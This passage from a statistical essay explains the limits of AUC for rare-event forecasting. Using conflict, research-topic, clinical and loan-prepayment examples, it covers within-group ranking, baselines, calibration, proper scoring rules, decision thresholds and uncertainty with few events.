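Flagging the 20 listed countries every month catches 80 onsets with 920 false alarms. This is slightly better than the model in the first two-by-two table, which caught 80 onsets with 990 false alarms. That table therefore doesn't show that the model could do more than identify dangerous countries.

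Suppose a second model uses the same list but also identifies the exact months in which those 80 conflicts begin, and scores them above everything else. That would be an extraordinary forecast, but its AUC would be only 0.89. The increase is small because the fixed list already ranks most of the pairs correctly by placing dangerous countries above safe ones.

### Pairs within a country, within a month and across both

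The pairs in this test can be divided according to what the two cases have in common. Suppose each listed country has four onsets, the other 20 onsets happen in 20 different countries, and two conflicts begin every month. The fixed list then gives these results:

| Pairs | Number | AUC | Question they answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same country, different months | 4,660 | 0.500 | When is a conflict likely to begin in this country? |
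| Same month, different countries | 19,800 | 0.854 | Where is a conflict likely to begin this month? |
| Different countries and months | 965,540 | 0.855 | A mixture of where and when |
| All pairs | 990,000 | 0.854 | |

Over 97% of the pairs differ in both country and month. A typical pair might compare Mali in March 2022 with Portugal in October 2024, a comparison that users don't normally need to make. The list would help a ministry that sends out investigators each month, because the ministry needs to compare countries in the same month. It would not help an embassy decide when to evacuate its staff, which requires comparing months in the same country. The pooled AUC of 0.85 covers all pairs, so it doesn't distinguish between these two uses.

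Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, give a general way to split the AUC by groups of cases. Let m and n be the total numbers of positives and negatives, mᵍ the positives in group g, and nʰ the negatives in group h. AUC(g, h) is the AUC for pairs with the positive from g and the negative from h. The pooled figure is a weighted average:

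AUC = the sum of (mᵍnʰ/mn) × AUC(g, h) over all g and h

The terms where g = h measure ranking within groups. Their weight is small when there are many groups. With 200 countries, only about one pair in 200 is within a country. Sudjianto and Liu are concerned with credit approval and fraud detection, where a good overall AUC can hide poor performance on some kinds of customers.

The pooled AUC can also be too low. Suppose a model ranks patients perfectly within each of two hospitals, but everyone at the second hospital scores higher than everyone at the first because its doctors order more tests. If the two hospitals have equal numbers of positives and equal numbers of negatives, the pooled AUC is only 0.75, even though a doctor at either hospital deciding which of her own patients to treat first would have a perfect ranking.

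The within-month AUC is the proportion of same-month pairs, pooled across all months, that are ranked correctly. Months without an onset contribute no pairs. With a rolling origin, this AUC has the further advantage of never comparing scores from models fitted at different dates.

### Forecasting which research topics will be cited

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, tried to predict which new combinations of scientific concepts would attract many citations. They assembled 37,960 concepts from optics and quantum physics and linked two concepts if any of about 21 million papers mentioned both in its title or abstract. For each unlinked pair, they calculated 141 features, such as the number of links each concept had and how many citations papers on it had received.

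Gu and Krenn trained a neural network on features from 2016 to predict whether a pair of concepts would have at least 100 citations by 2019. They then gave it the 2019 features of 10 million randomly chosen unlinked pairs and compared its scores with citations by 2022. This is a real temporal hold-out, and all the training outcomes were known by the forecast origin, 2019. But they extracted the list of concepts from preprints published up to February 2023, so it can include concepts that were obscure in 2019 and became common later, which a forecaster in 2019 could not have listed. It's hard to say whether this raised or lowered the AUC.

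The AUC on the later pairs was 0.948. A network with only one of the 141 features, the Simpson similarity, had an AUC of 0.888. The Simpson similarity is the number of other concepts linked to both members of the pair, divided by the number of links of the less connected member. Adding the other 140 features more than halved the share of wrongly ranked comparisons, from 11.2% to 5.2%, but a reader who saw only the 0.948 would not know how well one feature does alone.

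Both figures are high partly because almost all the negatives are easy. The 10 million pairs averaged 0.029 citations each over the three years. Most pairs of concepts never appear together in a paper, so they can't collect citations. The AUC therefore mostly compares highly cited pairs with pairs that no one studied, and a model can score well by predicting which concepts researchers will combine at all.

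Gu and Krenn recognised this and ran a second test on only the pairs that became linked within three years. They trained a network to separate pairs with at least 100 citations from pairs with at most five. Its AUC was about 0.67 on the later data and just above 0.7 on held-out pairs from the training period. Even this test leaves out pairs with 6 to 99 citations, which would be the hardest to separate from the highly cited ones.

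For a scientist choosing her next project, 0.67 is the more relevant result because she needs to know whether people will cite her paper. She doesn't need a forecast of whether the link will appear, since her own paper will create it.

In a smaller comparison, Gu and Krenn also found that a network trained to predict at least 10 citations was slightly better at ranking pairs by whether they reached 50 than a network trained to predict at least 50. They suggest that the lower threshold provides more varied positive examples, or that citation patterns changed over time. Both networks may also have mainly learned to recognise pairs that researchers would take up.

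### How many of the flagged topics succeed

Gu and Krenn don't state a precision, but their figures set a limit on it. Let p be the share of pairs with at least 10 citations. These pairs contribute at least 10p to the average number of citations per pair, which is 0.029, so p is at most 0.0029, or 0.29%.

At one threshold for predicting 10 citations, their model had a true positive rate of 0.83 and a false positive rate of 0.10. The precision formula then gives:

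Precision ≤ 0.0029 × 0.83 / (0.0029 × 0.83 + 0.9971 × 0.10) ≈ 0.024

At most 2.4% of the flagged pairs reach 10 citations, although the AUC for this task is 0.94. Among 10 million pairs, the model would make at most about 24,000 correct predictions and nearly a million wrong ones. The true precision is probably well below 2.4%, because that limit assumes every cited pair had exactly 10 citations.

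This is a harsh way to judge the model, because nobody would use a threshold that flags a million research ideas. The model did far better at the top of its ranking, where pairs earned on average more than 1,000 times as many citations as the average pair, or at least about 29 each. This shows that the model concentrated highly cited topics at the top of a very long list, but a few famous successes could account for the high average, so it doesn't show how many of the top pairs did well. Repeating the calculation for the pairs ranked highest by Simpson similarity alone would show how much the other features contributed at the top of the ranking.

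The first suggestion on such a list can still be useless. When Gu and Krenn retrained the network and ranked about 694 million pairs that were unlinked in January 2023, the top pair was "renewable energy" and "cancer cell", which they call a very high-risk bet.

### Easy and hard negatives in science forecasting

Gu and Krenn took ideas for their network features from Science4Cast, a 2021 contest to forecast AI research. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) describes the contest and extends it to several versions of the task. The models ranked 10 million unlinked pairs of concepts by how likely each pair was to appear together in a paper within one, three or five years.

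The best AUC was 0.93 for predicting at least one joint paper and above 0.99 for predicting at least three. Krenn and colleagues found the second result surprising and suggested studying this "quasi-deterministic" pattern further. Easy negatives may explain part of it, since pairs that appear together in three or more papers within a few years probably differ more from a random pair than pairs that appear together once. Requiring more joint papers can therefore raise the AUC even though it makes the event rarer.

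Two formulas that needed no training also did well. One added the two concepts' numbers of links and beat some of the trained models. The other counted the concepts linked to both, and its AUC was consistently close to those of the best trained models.

Lu (2022), *Predicting Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence with Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, describes the winning entry. Lu trained on links formed from 2012 to 2014, tuned on links formed from 2015 to 2017, and submitted predictions for the next three years. A model built from decision trees reached an AUC of 0.9029 on the tuning data after five minutes of training, while a neural network took 97 minutes to reach 0.9030. The tree model's most important features were the numbers of links each concept had gained in the previous two years, which means that much of the ranking depended on which concepts were already gaining links.

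Only 0.178% of the unlinked pairs became linked between 2014 and 2017. Lu tried to include more hard negatives in training by choosing unlinked pairs according to how many links their concepts had, but this didn't produce the expected gain. One possible reason is that a test on randomly chosen negatives contains few hard ones, so handling them better would raise a model's AUC only slightly.

In *A research world model of power engineering learns its dynamics*, Sui, Zhang and Lin (November 2026) used 1.1 million papers to forecast which methods researchers would apply to which problems or objects for the first time within 24 months. They tested these forecasts mainly by average precision with hard negatives, which they define as unlinked pairs whose concepts share no neighbour. This definition is questionable because concepts that researchers are about to combine often share neighbours already,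 so pairs with no shared neighbours may be easier to reject than pairs with many.

Their other test is more convincing. They ranked about two million unlinked pairs, each joining one of the 1,500 busiest methods to one of the 1,500 busiest problems or objects, so obscure concepts could not supply easy negatives. They then checked how many of the top 100 pairs researchers had linked within 24 months, and compared the result with that of the Adamic-Adar index, a formula that counts shared neighbours and gives less weight to those with many links.

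| Share of pairs linked within 24 months | From December 2015 | From December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's top 100 | 49% | 72% |
| Adamic-Adar top 100 | 30% | 23% |
| All candidate pairs | 1.40% | 1.75% |

When only pairs that no earlier paper had mentioned together under any spelling or synonym were counted, the model's share for December 2019 fell to 50% and the formula's to 15%. So some of the original successes were pairs already in the literature under other names, but the model still did better than the formula.

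The size of that lead also depends on the model used for comparison. For links between other kinds of concept, such as two methods, Sui and colleagues compared their model with LightGBM, a standard decision-tree program, using the same features of each pair, and they describe their margin over it as small. The 72% is a strong result in itself, but the gap between it and 23% is probably a poor guide to how much the more complicated model adds.

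### Where conflict begins and when

Real conflict forecasts show how much the AUC can depend on which cases are included. Mueller and Rauh refitted their models every month from early 2005 to August 2020 and forecast outbreaks in the following month. One model used only conflict history, measured as the time since the last month with any battle deaths, since the last with at least 50 and since the last with at least 500. Another used the topics of news coverage, and a third used both. Mueller and Rauh then recalculated the AUC from the same forecasts for "hard cases", meaning countries with no battle deaths for ten years.

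| Features | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The history model had an excellent overall AUC of 0.92 but did no better than chance in countries that had long been at peace. Most outbreaks happen soon after an earlier conflict, so three numbers were enough to rank the positive first in most pairs. Adding news from four million newspaper articles did not improve the overall AUC in the first column, but the news provided all the forecasting power in countries that had long been at peace.

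The AUCs in the two columns can even move in opposite directions. When Mueller and Rauh forecast a year ahead instead of a month, the combined model's AUC rose to 0.96 for all cases but fell from 0.79 to 0.73 for hard ones. The fall may be due to chance, since there are few hard cases, but the higher overall AUC doesn't show that the longer forecasts were better for the hard cases, where they were most needed.

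The hard-case AUC of 0.79 still mixes place and timing, because it compares different countries in different months. A long-peaceful country with constant news about terrorism might score high every month, as in the fixed list. There is some evidence that the news also helps predict timing. Topics such as trade and the economy make up less of the news before outbreaks, and terrorism makes up more. Mueller and Rauh report that many of these shifts remain after they allow for lasting differences between countries.

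Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2022), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*, investigated place and timing much more directly. They forecast local violence a year ahead in Indonesian subdistricts and Colombian municipalities, using hundreds of features. The detailed results are in the team's earlier working paper, Blattman, Dube and colleagues (2019). These are the AUCs for predicting at least five violent incidents in a year:

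| What the model used | Indonesia, 2008–2014 | Colombia, 1998–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.935 | 0.916 |
| Only features that stay fixed, such as terrain | 0.920 | 0.875 |
| Only features that change, such as crop prices | 0.874 | 0.829 |
| Each place's past frequency of such years | 0.880 | 0.849 |
| Whether the previous year was such a year | 0.808 | 0.748 |

Features that don't change over time can't predict when violence will happen, yet they produced almost the full AUC in Indonesia and most of it in Colombia. The team also trained models on half of the locations, using all years, and tested them on the other half. The AUCs were 0.941 and 0.917, practically the same as for forecasting the next year. This suggests that both tasks depended mainly on recognising the kind of place where violence happens.

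To isolate timing, the team predicted how far each location's number of incidents would differ from its past average. In Indonesia, the model explained about 1% of this variation. In Colombia, it did slightly worse than a constant prediction.

Defining the event as a change doesn't necessarily remove the effect of place. The team also predicted large increases in violence from one year to the next, about four or five extra incidents. The full model's AUCs were 0.841 in Indonesia and 0.798 in Colombia, but models with only fixed features did almost as well, with AUCs of 0.840 and 0.768. Large increases tend to happen where violence is already common, so a model can rank them well by identifying volatile places, even if it can't predict which year will be worse.

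The timing of local violence may still be predictable. Bazzi and colleagues had at most 14 years of training data, so droughts or price shocks in a test year could be unlike any in that data. Governments may also send troops where they expect trouble and prevent it, which would make accurate warnings look wrong. Mueller and Rauh's monthly news data could contain signals that annual records miss. But we can't tell from these two studies, because Mueller and Rauh's AUCs reflect how well their models predict both where and when violence occurs, and Bazzi and colleagues measured timing within a location by squared error, not AUC.

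The models are still useful to a government deciding where to station its police next year, because they accurately identify dangerous places before the year begins. They would be a poor basis for deciding when to send reinforcements.

### A simple baseline beside every AUC

A baseline is a simple forecast tested on the same cases as the model, to show how much of the AUC a forecaster could get with very little effort. Using last year's outcome as the forecast shows how much of the AUC comes from the event persisting from year to year. Using the event's past frequency in each place shows how much comes from knowing the place. Using a single strong feature, like Gu and Krenn's similarity measure, shows how much the rest of the model adds.

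A weak baseline can make a model look good. In the Indonesian data, a forecast based only on whether each of the past two years had at least five incidents left many places tied and had an AUC of 0.854. Adding the numbers of past incidents, deaths and injuries and the amount of damage raised the AUC to 0.925. The full model reached 0.939 in the same comparison. It improved on the yes-or-no baseline by 0.085, but 0.071 of that came from recording past violence in more detail.

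A simple regression on the last two years' outcomes, the average for the surrounding district or department, and population also had high AUCs, 0.914 in Indonesia and 0.870 in Colombia. The full models' AUCs were 0.021 and 0.046 higher. Blattman and colleagues acknowledge that these gains may be modest for so much data collection and computing.

A small increase in AUC from 0.914 to 0.935 still removes about a quarter of the wrongly ranked pairs, which could matter a great deal if those pairs include the cases users care about. The baseline's AUC on all cases can't show whether they do. Mueller and Rauh's history model matched their combined model at 0.92 overall, and only the separate test on long-peaceful countries showed how much the news helped. Forecasters should report the baseline's AUC for the hard cases as well as for the whole test.

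## Probabilities and decisions that AUC does not assess

A ministry that receives a forecast of an 8% chance of conflict in a country needs to know whether conflict follows such forecasts about 8% of the time, and whether 8% is high enough to act on. It can't learn either from the AUC, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if events to which it assigns a probability of 8% happen about 8% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it assigns. Suppose the model in the invented early-warning test assigns only two probabilities, 7.5% to each of the 1,070 country-months it flags and 0.22% to each of the other 8,930. Conflicts began in 80 of the flagged country-months and 20 of the others, so both probabilities match the observed rates.

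Halving both probabilities doesn't change the order of the country-months, so the AUC stays at 0.85. But the forecasts now add up to 50 expected conflicts in a test that had 100.

Analysts often describe such errors with two numbers. They convert each stated probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fit a line that links these to the outcomes:

Log-odds of the event = intercept + slope × stated log-odds

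A calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, forecasts of 90% and 10% correspond to real risks of 75% and 25%. When the slope is 1, a negative intercept means the probabilities are too high, and a positive one means they are too low. With the slope fixed at 1, the halved forecasts have an intercept of about 0.7, because halving a small probability roughly halves its odds and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69.

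A model can have an ideal calibration intercept and slope and still give wrong probabilities in part of its range, if errors elsewhere offset them. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) therefore recommends a smoothed plot of observed frequencies against predicted probabilities, alongside the AUC and a measure of how useful the model is for decisions. It notes that medical researchers report calibration less often than ranking, although poor calibration can lead doctors to treat too many or too few patients.

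### Why probabilities go wrong in later years

A random split is a mild test of calibration because it gives the training and test cases nearly the same base rate, but the base rate can change in later years. Suppose a turbulent period doubles the odds of conflict in every country-month of the invented test. About 189 conflicts then begin instead of 100, but the model still forecasts 100 and its AUC stays at about 0.85.

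When interest rates fall, many borrowers refinance their mortgages and repay the old loans early. In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) separately monitored the intercept and slope of models that predict which loans borrowers will repay early each month, an event with a base rate of about 1.5%. The monitoring ran from January 2016 to August 2025. By January 2018, there was strong enough evidence to set off an alarm that the intercept had moved by more than 0.10, or about 10% in the odds. The main test for a fall in the slope did not set off an alarm at any point.

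The intercept alarm went off in the same month for a model frozen in 2015 and for one that Xu refitted every January, so yearly refitting didn't keep the probabilities at the right level. A more sensitive test also detected a fall in the frozen model's slope in April 2018 and a rise in the refitted model's slope in August 2019.

Calibration can also fail when the base rate hardly changes. Zhan, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, built a model to identify patients who would be very thirsty soon after surgery. They tested it on 278 randomly held-out patients and then on 152 patients from the following five months.

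| | Random patients | Later patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Calibration slope | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.03 | −1.23 |
| Share of thirsty patients flagged | 86% | 96% |
| Share of other patients flagged | 19% | 43% |

The AUC barely fell, but the probabilities became too high on average and too extreme. If the slope and intercept come from the same fitted line, a later patient given a 90% risk had a real risk of about 51%. At the 50% threshold that Zhan and colleagues had fixed in advance, the model flagged 32 of the 75 later patients who weren't very thirsty.

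The outcome affected 77 of the 152 later patients (51%), compared with 55% of the patients used to develop and first test the model, so a change in the base rate explains little of the failure. None of the model's six features differed significantly between the two periods. Yet the model flagged 70% of the later patients and only 55% of the randomly selected test patients, so the features may have occurred in different combinations. The sample is small, but the 95% interval for the slope, 0.45 to 0.79, is well below 1.

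### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects a model's probabilities without refitting the model. The analyst estimates the intercept and slope of a line from recent cases with known outcomes, then uses the line to convert each new forecast. If the slope is positive, the AUC stays the same.

If only the overall level is wrong, the analyst can fix the slope at 1 and choose the intercept that makes the forecast number of events match the observed number. Xu recommends this correction when the intercept has drifted, and a review of the whole model when the slope has fallen too far. Estimating the slope takes more data because it requires enough events among both high-risk and low-risk cases.

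The recent cases, like training rows, must have complete outcomes, so with a 12-month horizon the correction lags at least a year behind events. The correction is also imprecise when events are rare. The invented test has about 24 conflicts a year, and chance alone could easily move that number between 14 and 34. A team that recalibrated on a single year could mistake a chance increase in conflicts for a lasting rise in risk. Using several years gives a steadier estimate but reacts more slowly to real change.

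The team also needs new cases to test the recalibrated model. Zhan and colleagues didn't report results for a recalibrated version of the thirst model because, they say, testing it would require new patients.

### Brier score and log loss

Two common measures assess the probabilities themselves: the Brier score, familiar from the tests of language models, and the log loss. For N cases with stated probabilities pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ (1 or 0), the formulas are:

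Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log loss = −(1/N) × the sum of [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better for both. If a conflict follows a forecast of 7.5%, that case adds 0.925², or 0.856, to the sum for the Brier score and −ln 0.075, or 2.59, to the sum for the log loss. If no conflict follows, it adds only 0.006 and 0.078. The whole invented test gives these results:

| Forecast | AUC | Conflicts forecast | Brier score | Log loss |
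|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 0.85 | 100 | 0.00940 | 0.0426 |
| Same model, probabilities halved | 0.85 | 50 | 0.00955 | 0.0447 |
| Always the base rate, 1% | 0.50 | 100 | 0.00990 | 0.0560 |

Both measures reward a forecaster for stating the probability she really believes. Suppose the true risk is p and she states q. Her expected Brier score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

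She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when q equals p. The expected log loss is also lowest at that point. Statisticians call measures with this property proper scoring rules.

The term p(1 − p) also explains why the Brier scores in the table are so small. A forecaster who always states the base rate π gets a score of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when half the cases are positive but 0.0099 when 1% are. A Brier score of 0.0094 is therefore only 5% lower than the score from stating the base rate for every country. The halved forecasts are miscalibrated but still score 3.6% lower than the base rate, so beating the base rate doesn't show that a model is calibrated.

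A model can be useful even if it improves the Brier score only slightly. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that even perfect probabilities score close to the base-rate forecast if most real risks are close to the average. In the invented test, the model improves the Brier score by only 5%, but conflict is 33 times as likely in a flagged country-month as in an unflagged one.

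Raw Brier scores from different datasets are hard to compare for the same reason. *Risk-Informed Complaint Management in Neurosurgery* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicted which patient complaints would grow into serious disputes. Its Brier score was 0.119 on cases from 2023 to 2025. The thirst model had a much worse score on later patients, 0.192, but improved more on the score it would have got by always predicting the base rate. About 16.5% of the complaints escalated over the whole study, so predicting that rate for every complaint would score about 0.138. The equivalent for the later thirst patients is 0.250. The thirst model's score was 23% lower than this baseline, and the complaint model's was about 14% lower than its own.

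*The problem with the Brier score* argues that the measure is too lenient towards forecasts of zero. If an event has a true probability of 10%, the expected Brier score is 0.100 for a forecast of 0% and 0.113 for a forecast of 25%. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster who rules the event out does better. Under the log loss, the 25% forecast does far better, because the loss is infinite if an event happens after a forecast of 0%. The Brier score's ranking is mathematically sound, since 0 is closer to 10 than 25 is, but it is a poor guide for anyone preparing for a disaster, because a forecast of zero would never lead them to act. The drawback of the log loss is that one confident mistake can outweigh thousands of good forecasts.

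### When to act on a forecast

How high a probability must be to justify action depends on the costs of the two kinds of error. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the probability of the event is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and not acting has an expected cost of pM. Acting is better when:

p > F/(F + M)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, t. If a miss costs a ministry 24 times as much as a false alarm, t is 1/25, or 4%.

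M is the harm that acting would have prevented, which may be much less than the total harm of the event. If diplomacy prevents one war in ten, M is about a tenth of the harm of a war. Manski (2026) derives the medical version in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, where M is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it.

With calibrated forecasts, the ministry acts on the country-months at 7.5% and ignores those at 0.22%. Halving the probabilities leaves the AUC at 0.85 but lowers the higher forecast to 3.7%, which is below the threshold, so the ministry never acts.

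Net benefit puts a number on this difference. It counts true positives (TP) and subtracts false positives (FP), weighted by how much less a false alarm matters than a miss:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 4%, t/(1 − t) is 1/24. The calibrated model has 80 true positives and 990 false positives among 10,000 country-months, so its net benefit is 0.0080 − 0.0990/24 = 0.0039. That is worth as much to the ministry as catching 39 of the 100 conflicts with no false alarms. Never acting has a net benefit of 0, as do the halved forecasts. Acting on every country-month has a net benefit of −0.031, because the 9,900 false alarms far outweigh the benefit of catching all 100 conflicts.

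Net benefit is positive only when precision is higher than the threshold t. The model's precision of 7.5% is therefore high enough for a ministry with a threshold of 4%, but too low for one with a threshold of 10%.

Users may disagree about how harmful each kind of error is, so analysts often plot net benefit over a range of thresholds. Zhan and colleagues did this for the later patients and found that their model had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one at thresholds from about 1% to 74%. Badly calibrated probabilities can therefore still be useful if most of them fall on the correct side of the threshold.

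The team should fix the threshold before it sees the outcomes of the test years. Picking the threshold that works best on the test years would be tuning on them, and it can hide poor calibration. Raising the threshold for the later thirst patients until false alarms fell to an acceptable number would have improved the results, but nobody could have known the right threshold when those patients arrived. A threshold based on costs avoids this problem because the costs don't depend on the test outcomes. If the team instead chooses a threshold for its past performance, it should use the tuning years.

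### Hand's objection to the AUC

The statistician David Hand argues that the AUC is unsuitable for comparing models even when nobody knows the costs. In that situation, an analyst could list the plausible cost ratios, find the best threshold and the resulting loss for each, and average the losses, giving more weight to the more plausible ratios. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, shows that the AUC is equivalent to such an average. If the two costs are scaled to add up to 1, and π is again the base rate, then:

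Average loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC)

The formula holds only if the weight on each threshold is the share of cases to which the model gives that score, and this share differs between models. Suppose one calibrated model gives many countries scores near 2%, while another gives more of them scores near 30%. A threshold of 2% is right if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 30% is right if it is 2.3 times as bad. Comparing the two models by AUC therefore means evaluating them under different assumptions about the relative harm of misses and false alarms, even though the harm of missing a war does not depend on the model. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

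His alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every model, but choosing them is still difficult. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, recommend a default that gives the most weight to a threshold equal to the base rate. With a base rate of 1%, however, the weights decline so slowly that about half the total weight falls on thresholds above 29%. A ministry with a threshold of 4% should choose its own weights, an approach that Hand and Anagnostopoulos also consider ideal.

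Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the inconsistency comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. They consider this too optimistic because the best threshold on past data may not be the best on new data. They instead set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case and treat all cost ratios as equally likely. Under these assumptions, which are the same for every model, the expected loss falls linearly as the AUC rises. They also point out that Hand's argument doesn't affect the AUC's meaning as a measure of ranking.

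The reply removes the inconsistency but assumes an unusual user, one who sets the threshold at a random case's score and so is as likely to flag 9,900 of the 10,000 country-months as 100. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, accept that the AUC is consistent when users act on a fixed share of cases, as in medical screening, but object that it treats every share as equally likely. Both sides therefore accept the mathematics but disagree about which assumptions are reasonable. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later recommended choosing the measure according to how users will set the threshold and what they know about the costs. When events are rare, few users would flag most of the cases, which is a good reason not to rely on the AUC alone.

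### Can a ROC curve inform a decision?

Manski goes further than Hand, writing in July 2026 that he was "not aware of any use" of the ROC curve that coherently informs clinical decisions. A doctor needs the probability of illness given what she can observe, which the true and false positive rates alone don't provide.

This is a sound criticism of a study that reports only an AUC, but it is too strong as a claim about the whole curve. With the base rate and the action threshold, any point on the curve gives the net benefit:

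Net benefit = π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR × t/(1 − t)

For the invented model this is 0.01 × 0.80 − 0.99 × 0.10/24, which is again 0.0039. A ministry could compare every point on the curve in this way and choose the best one. Its choice could be wrong if it misjudges the base rate for the coming year or if the true and false positive rates change. In discussing diagnostic tests, Manski accepts that a doctor can calculate the probability of illness from such rates if she knows how common the illness is and the rates apply to her patients.

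A model whose ROC curve lies above another's everywhere has the higher net benefit at every action threshold, so a team can choose it without knowing the costs. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the costs. One model's curve is rarely highest throughout. Hand cites a comparison of several models on ten datasets, where this happened on only one.

Manski's criticism has less force when users can act on only a fixed number of cases. An agency that can investigate 20 countries a month can judge a model by its precision among the top 20, and halving every probability wouldn't change that list. But the agency needs calibrated probabilities to decide whether the twentieth country is worth investigating, or whether to hire more investigators. It also needs them if missing a conflict would do far more harm in some countries than in others, because it should then rank countries by the probability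 of conflict multiplied by the harm of missing it.

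## How uncertain an AUC is when few events occur

An AUC depends on which cases happen to be in the test. If a few different wars had occurred in the test years, the same model would have had a somewhat different AUC. When the event is rare, the size of this chance variation depends mainly on the number of positives, because the test already has plenty of negatives and adding more barely reduces the variation.

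### Why the positives set the margin of error

The AUC is the average, over all positives, of the share of negatives that score below each one. In the eight-country example, the shares for the three conflicts are 5/5, 4/5 and 3/5, so the AUC is 0.80.

An AUC is therefore an average of one share per positive, the share of negatives ranked below it. Thousands of negatives make each share very precise, but a test with 11 positives still averages only 11 shares. If one of the 11 conflicts had been ranked at the bottom instead of the top, the AUC would be about 0.09 lower, however many peaceful country-months the test contained.

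The standard error measures the typical distance between a measured AUC and the one that an unlimited supply of similar cases would give. For m positives, n negatives and an AUC of A, Hanley and McNeil give this formula:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above one random negative. Q₂ is the chance that one random positive scores above two random negatives.

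The term Q₂ − A² is the variance of the positives' shares. A positive that scores above a share p of the negatives has a chance p of beating one random negative and p² of beating two. Averaged over all positives, these chances are A and Q₂, and the average square minus the squared average is the variance. When n is large, the other terms almost vanish and the formula becomes:

SE ≈ √((Q₂ − A²)/m)

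Neither the number of negatives nor the base rate appears in it.

Hanley and McNeil also approximate the two chances from the AUC alone, as Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUC of 0.85, Q₁ is 0.7391, Q₂ is 0.7811 and A² is 0.7225, so Q₁ − A² is 0.0166 and Q₂ − A² is 0.0586. The 95% intervals below extend 1.96 standard errors on each side of 0.85.

| Positives | Negatives | Standard error | 95% interval |
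|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 989 | 0.073 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| 11 | 98,900 | 0.073 | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.024 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 0.008 | 0.83 to 0.87 |

Having a hundred times as many negatives would make no visible difference to the standard error. Even with only 11 negatives, the standard error for 11 positives would rise only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.085. A team needs about 90 positives for its estimate to fall within 0.05 of the true AUC in 95% of tests. At the rate quoted earlier, it would take almost 40 years for that many new mass killings to occur.

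The symmetric intervals for 11 positives are misleading near an AUC of 1. In simulations, Hanley and McNeil found that measured AUCs deviate further towards 0.5 than towards 1, especially when the AUC is high and the test sample is small. They suggest treating the AUC (A) as the proportion of correctly ordered pairs among A(1 − A)/SE² independent pairs, where SE is its standard error. This makes 11 positives equivalent to about 24 pairs, with fewer than four in the wrong order. An exact interval for that proportion runs from about 0.65 to 0.96.

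The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ can also fail for models with unusual rankings. For models A and B from the earlier example, which both had an AUC of 0.80 on 100 conflicts, the approximation gives a standard error of 0.027. The standard error calculated from the actual rankings is 0.040 for model A, whose AUC depends on how many conflicts end up at the bottom, and 0.004 for model B, which ranks all the conflicts together. Software can avoid the approximation by estimating the variances from the test data. For example, Stata's *roctab* command for ROC analysis does this by default, using a method that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988.

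### Rare events or few events?

In *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to separate the effect of a low event rate on the AUC from the effect of having few events. Some researchers have blamed the AUC's instability on the low rate. The simulation started from 3,081,420 mental health visits, one per patient, with 149 features such as diagnoses and earlier care. A suicide attempt followed 0.92% of the visits.

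They drew the features of real visits at random and generated the outcomes from fitted models, so they could vary the base rate (0.46%, 0.92% or 1.84%) independently of the number of rows (5,000 to a million). On each artificial dataset they trained a logistic regression, a ridge regression (which keeps the weights small) and a random forest, and estimated each model's AUC by tenfold cross-validation. They took the model's AUC on 1.6 million further cases as the true value. They repeated each combination 2,500 times.

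The average error of the estimated AUC depended on the number of events. It was close to zero at all three base rates with about 1,000 events or more. Intervals calculated from a formula contained the true AUC too rarely when there were few events, but did so about 95% of the time once there were 1,000. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting* (Minus, 2023), reached the same conclusion with bootstrap intervals.

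Having few events also made the models worse. With about 46 events, the logistic regression had a true AUC of 0.565 when the events were 0.46% of 10,000 rows and 0.571 when they were 0.92% of 5,000 rows. With a million rows, its true AUC was around 0.85 at every base rate. The ridge regression had a true AUC above 0.81 with the same 46 events.

The figure of 1,000 events is not a general minimum. Minus and colleagues didn't vary how strongly the features predict the outcome, and they note that strong predictors might reduce the number needed. Cross-validation also uses the same events for fitting and testing. In a temporal hold-out, the model is already fixed when the test begins, so having few positives makes the AUC imprecise but doesn't bias it. In the simulation, the errors in estimating precision, accuracy and the Brier score, unlike those for the AUC, also depended partly on the base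 rate.

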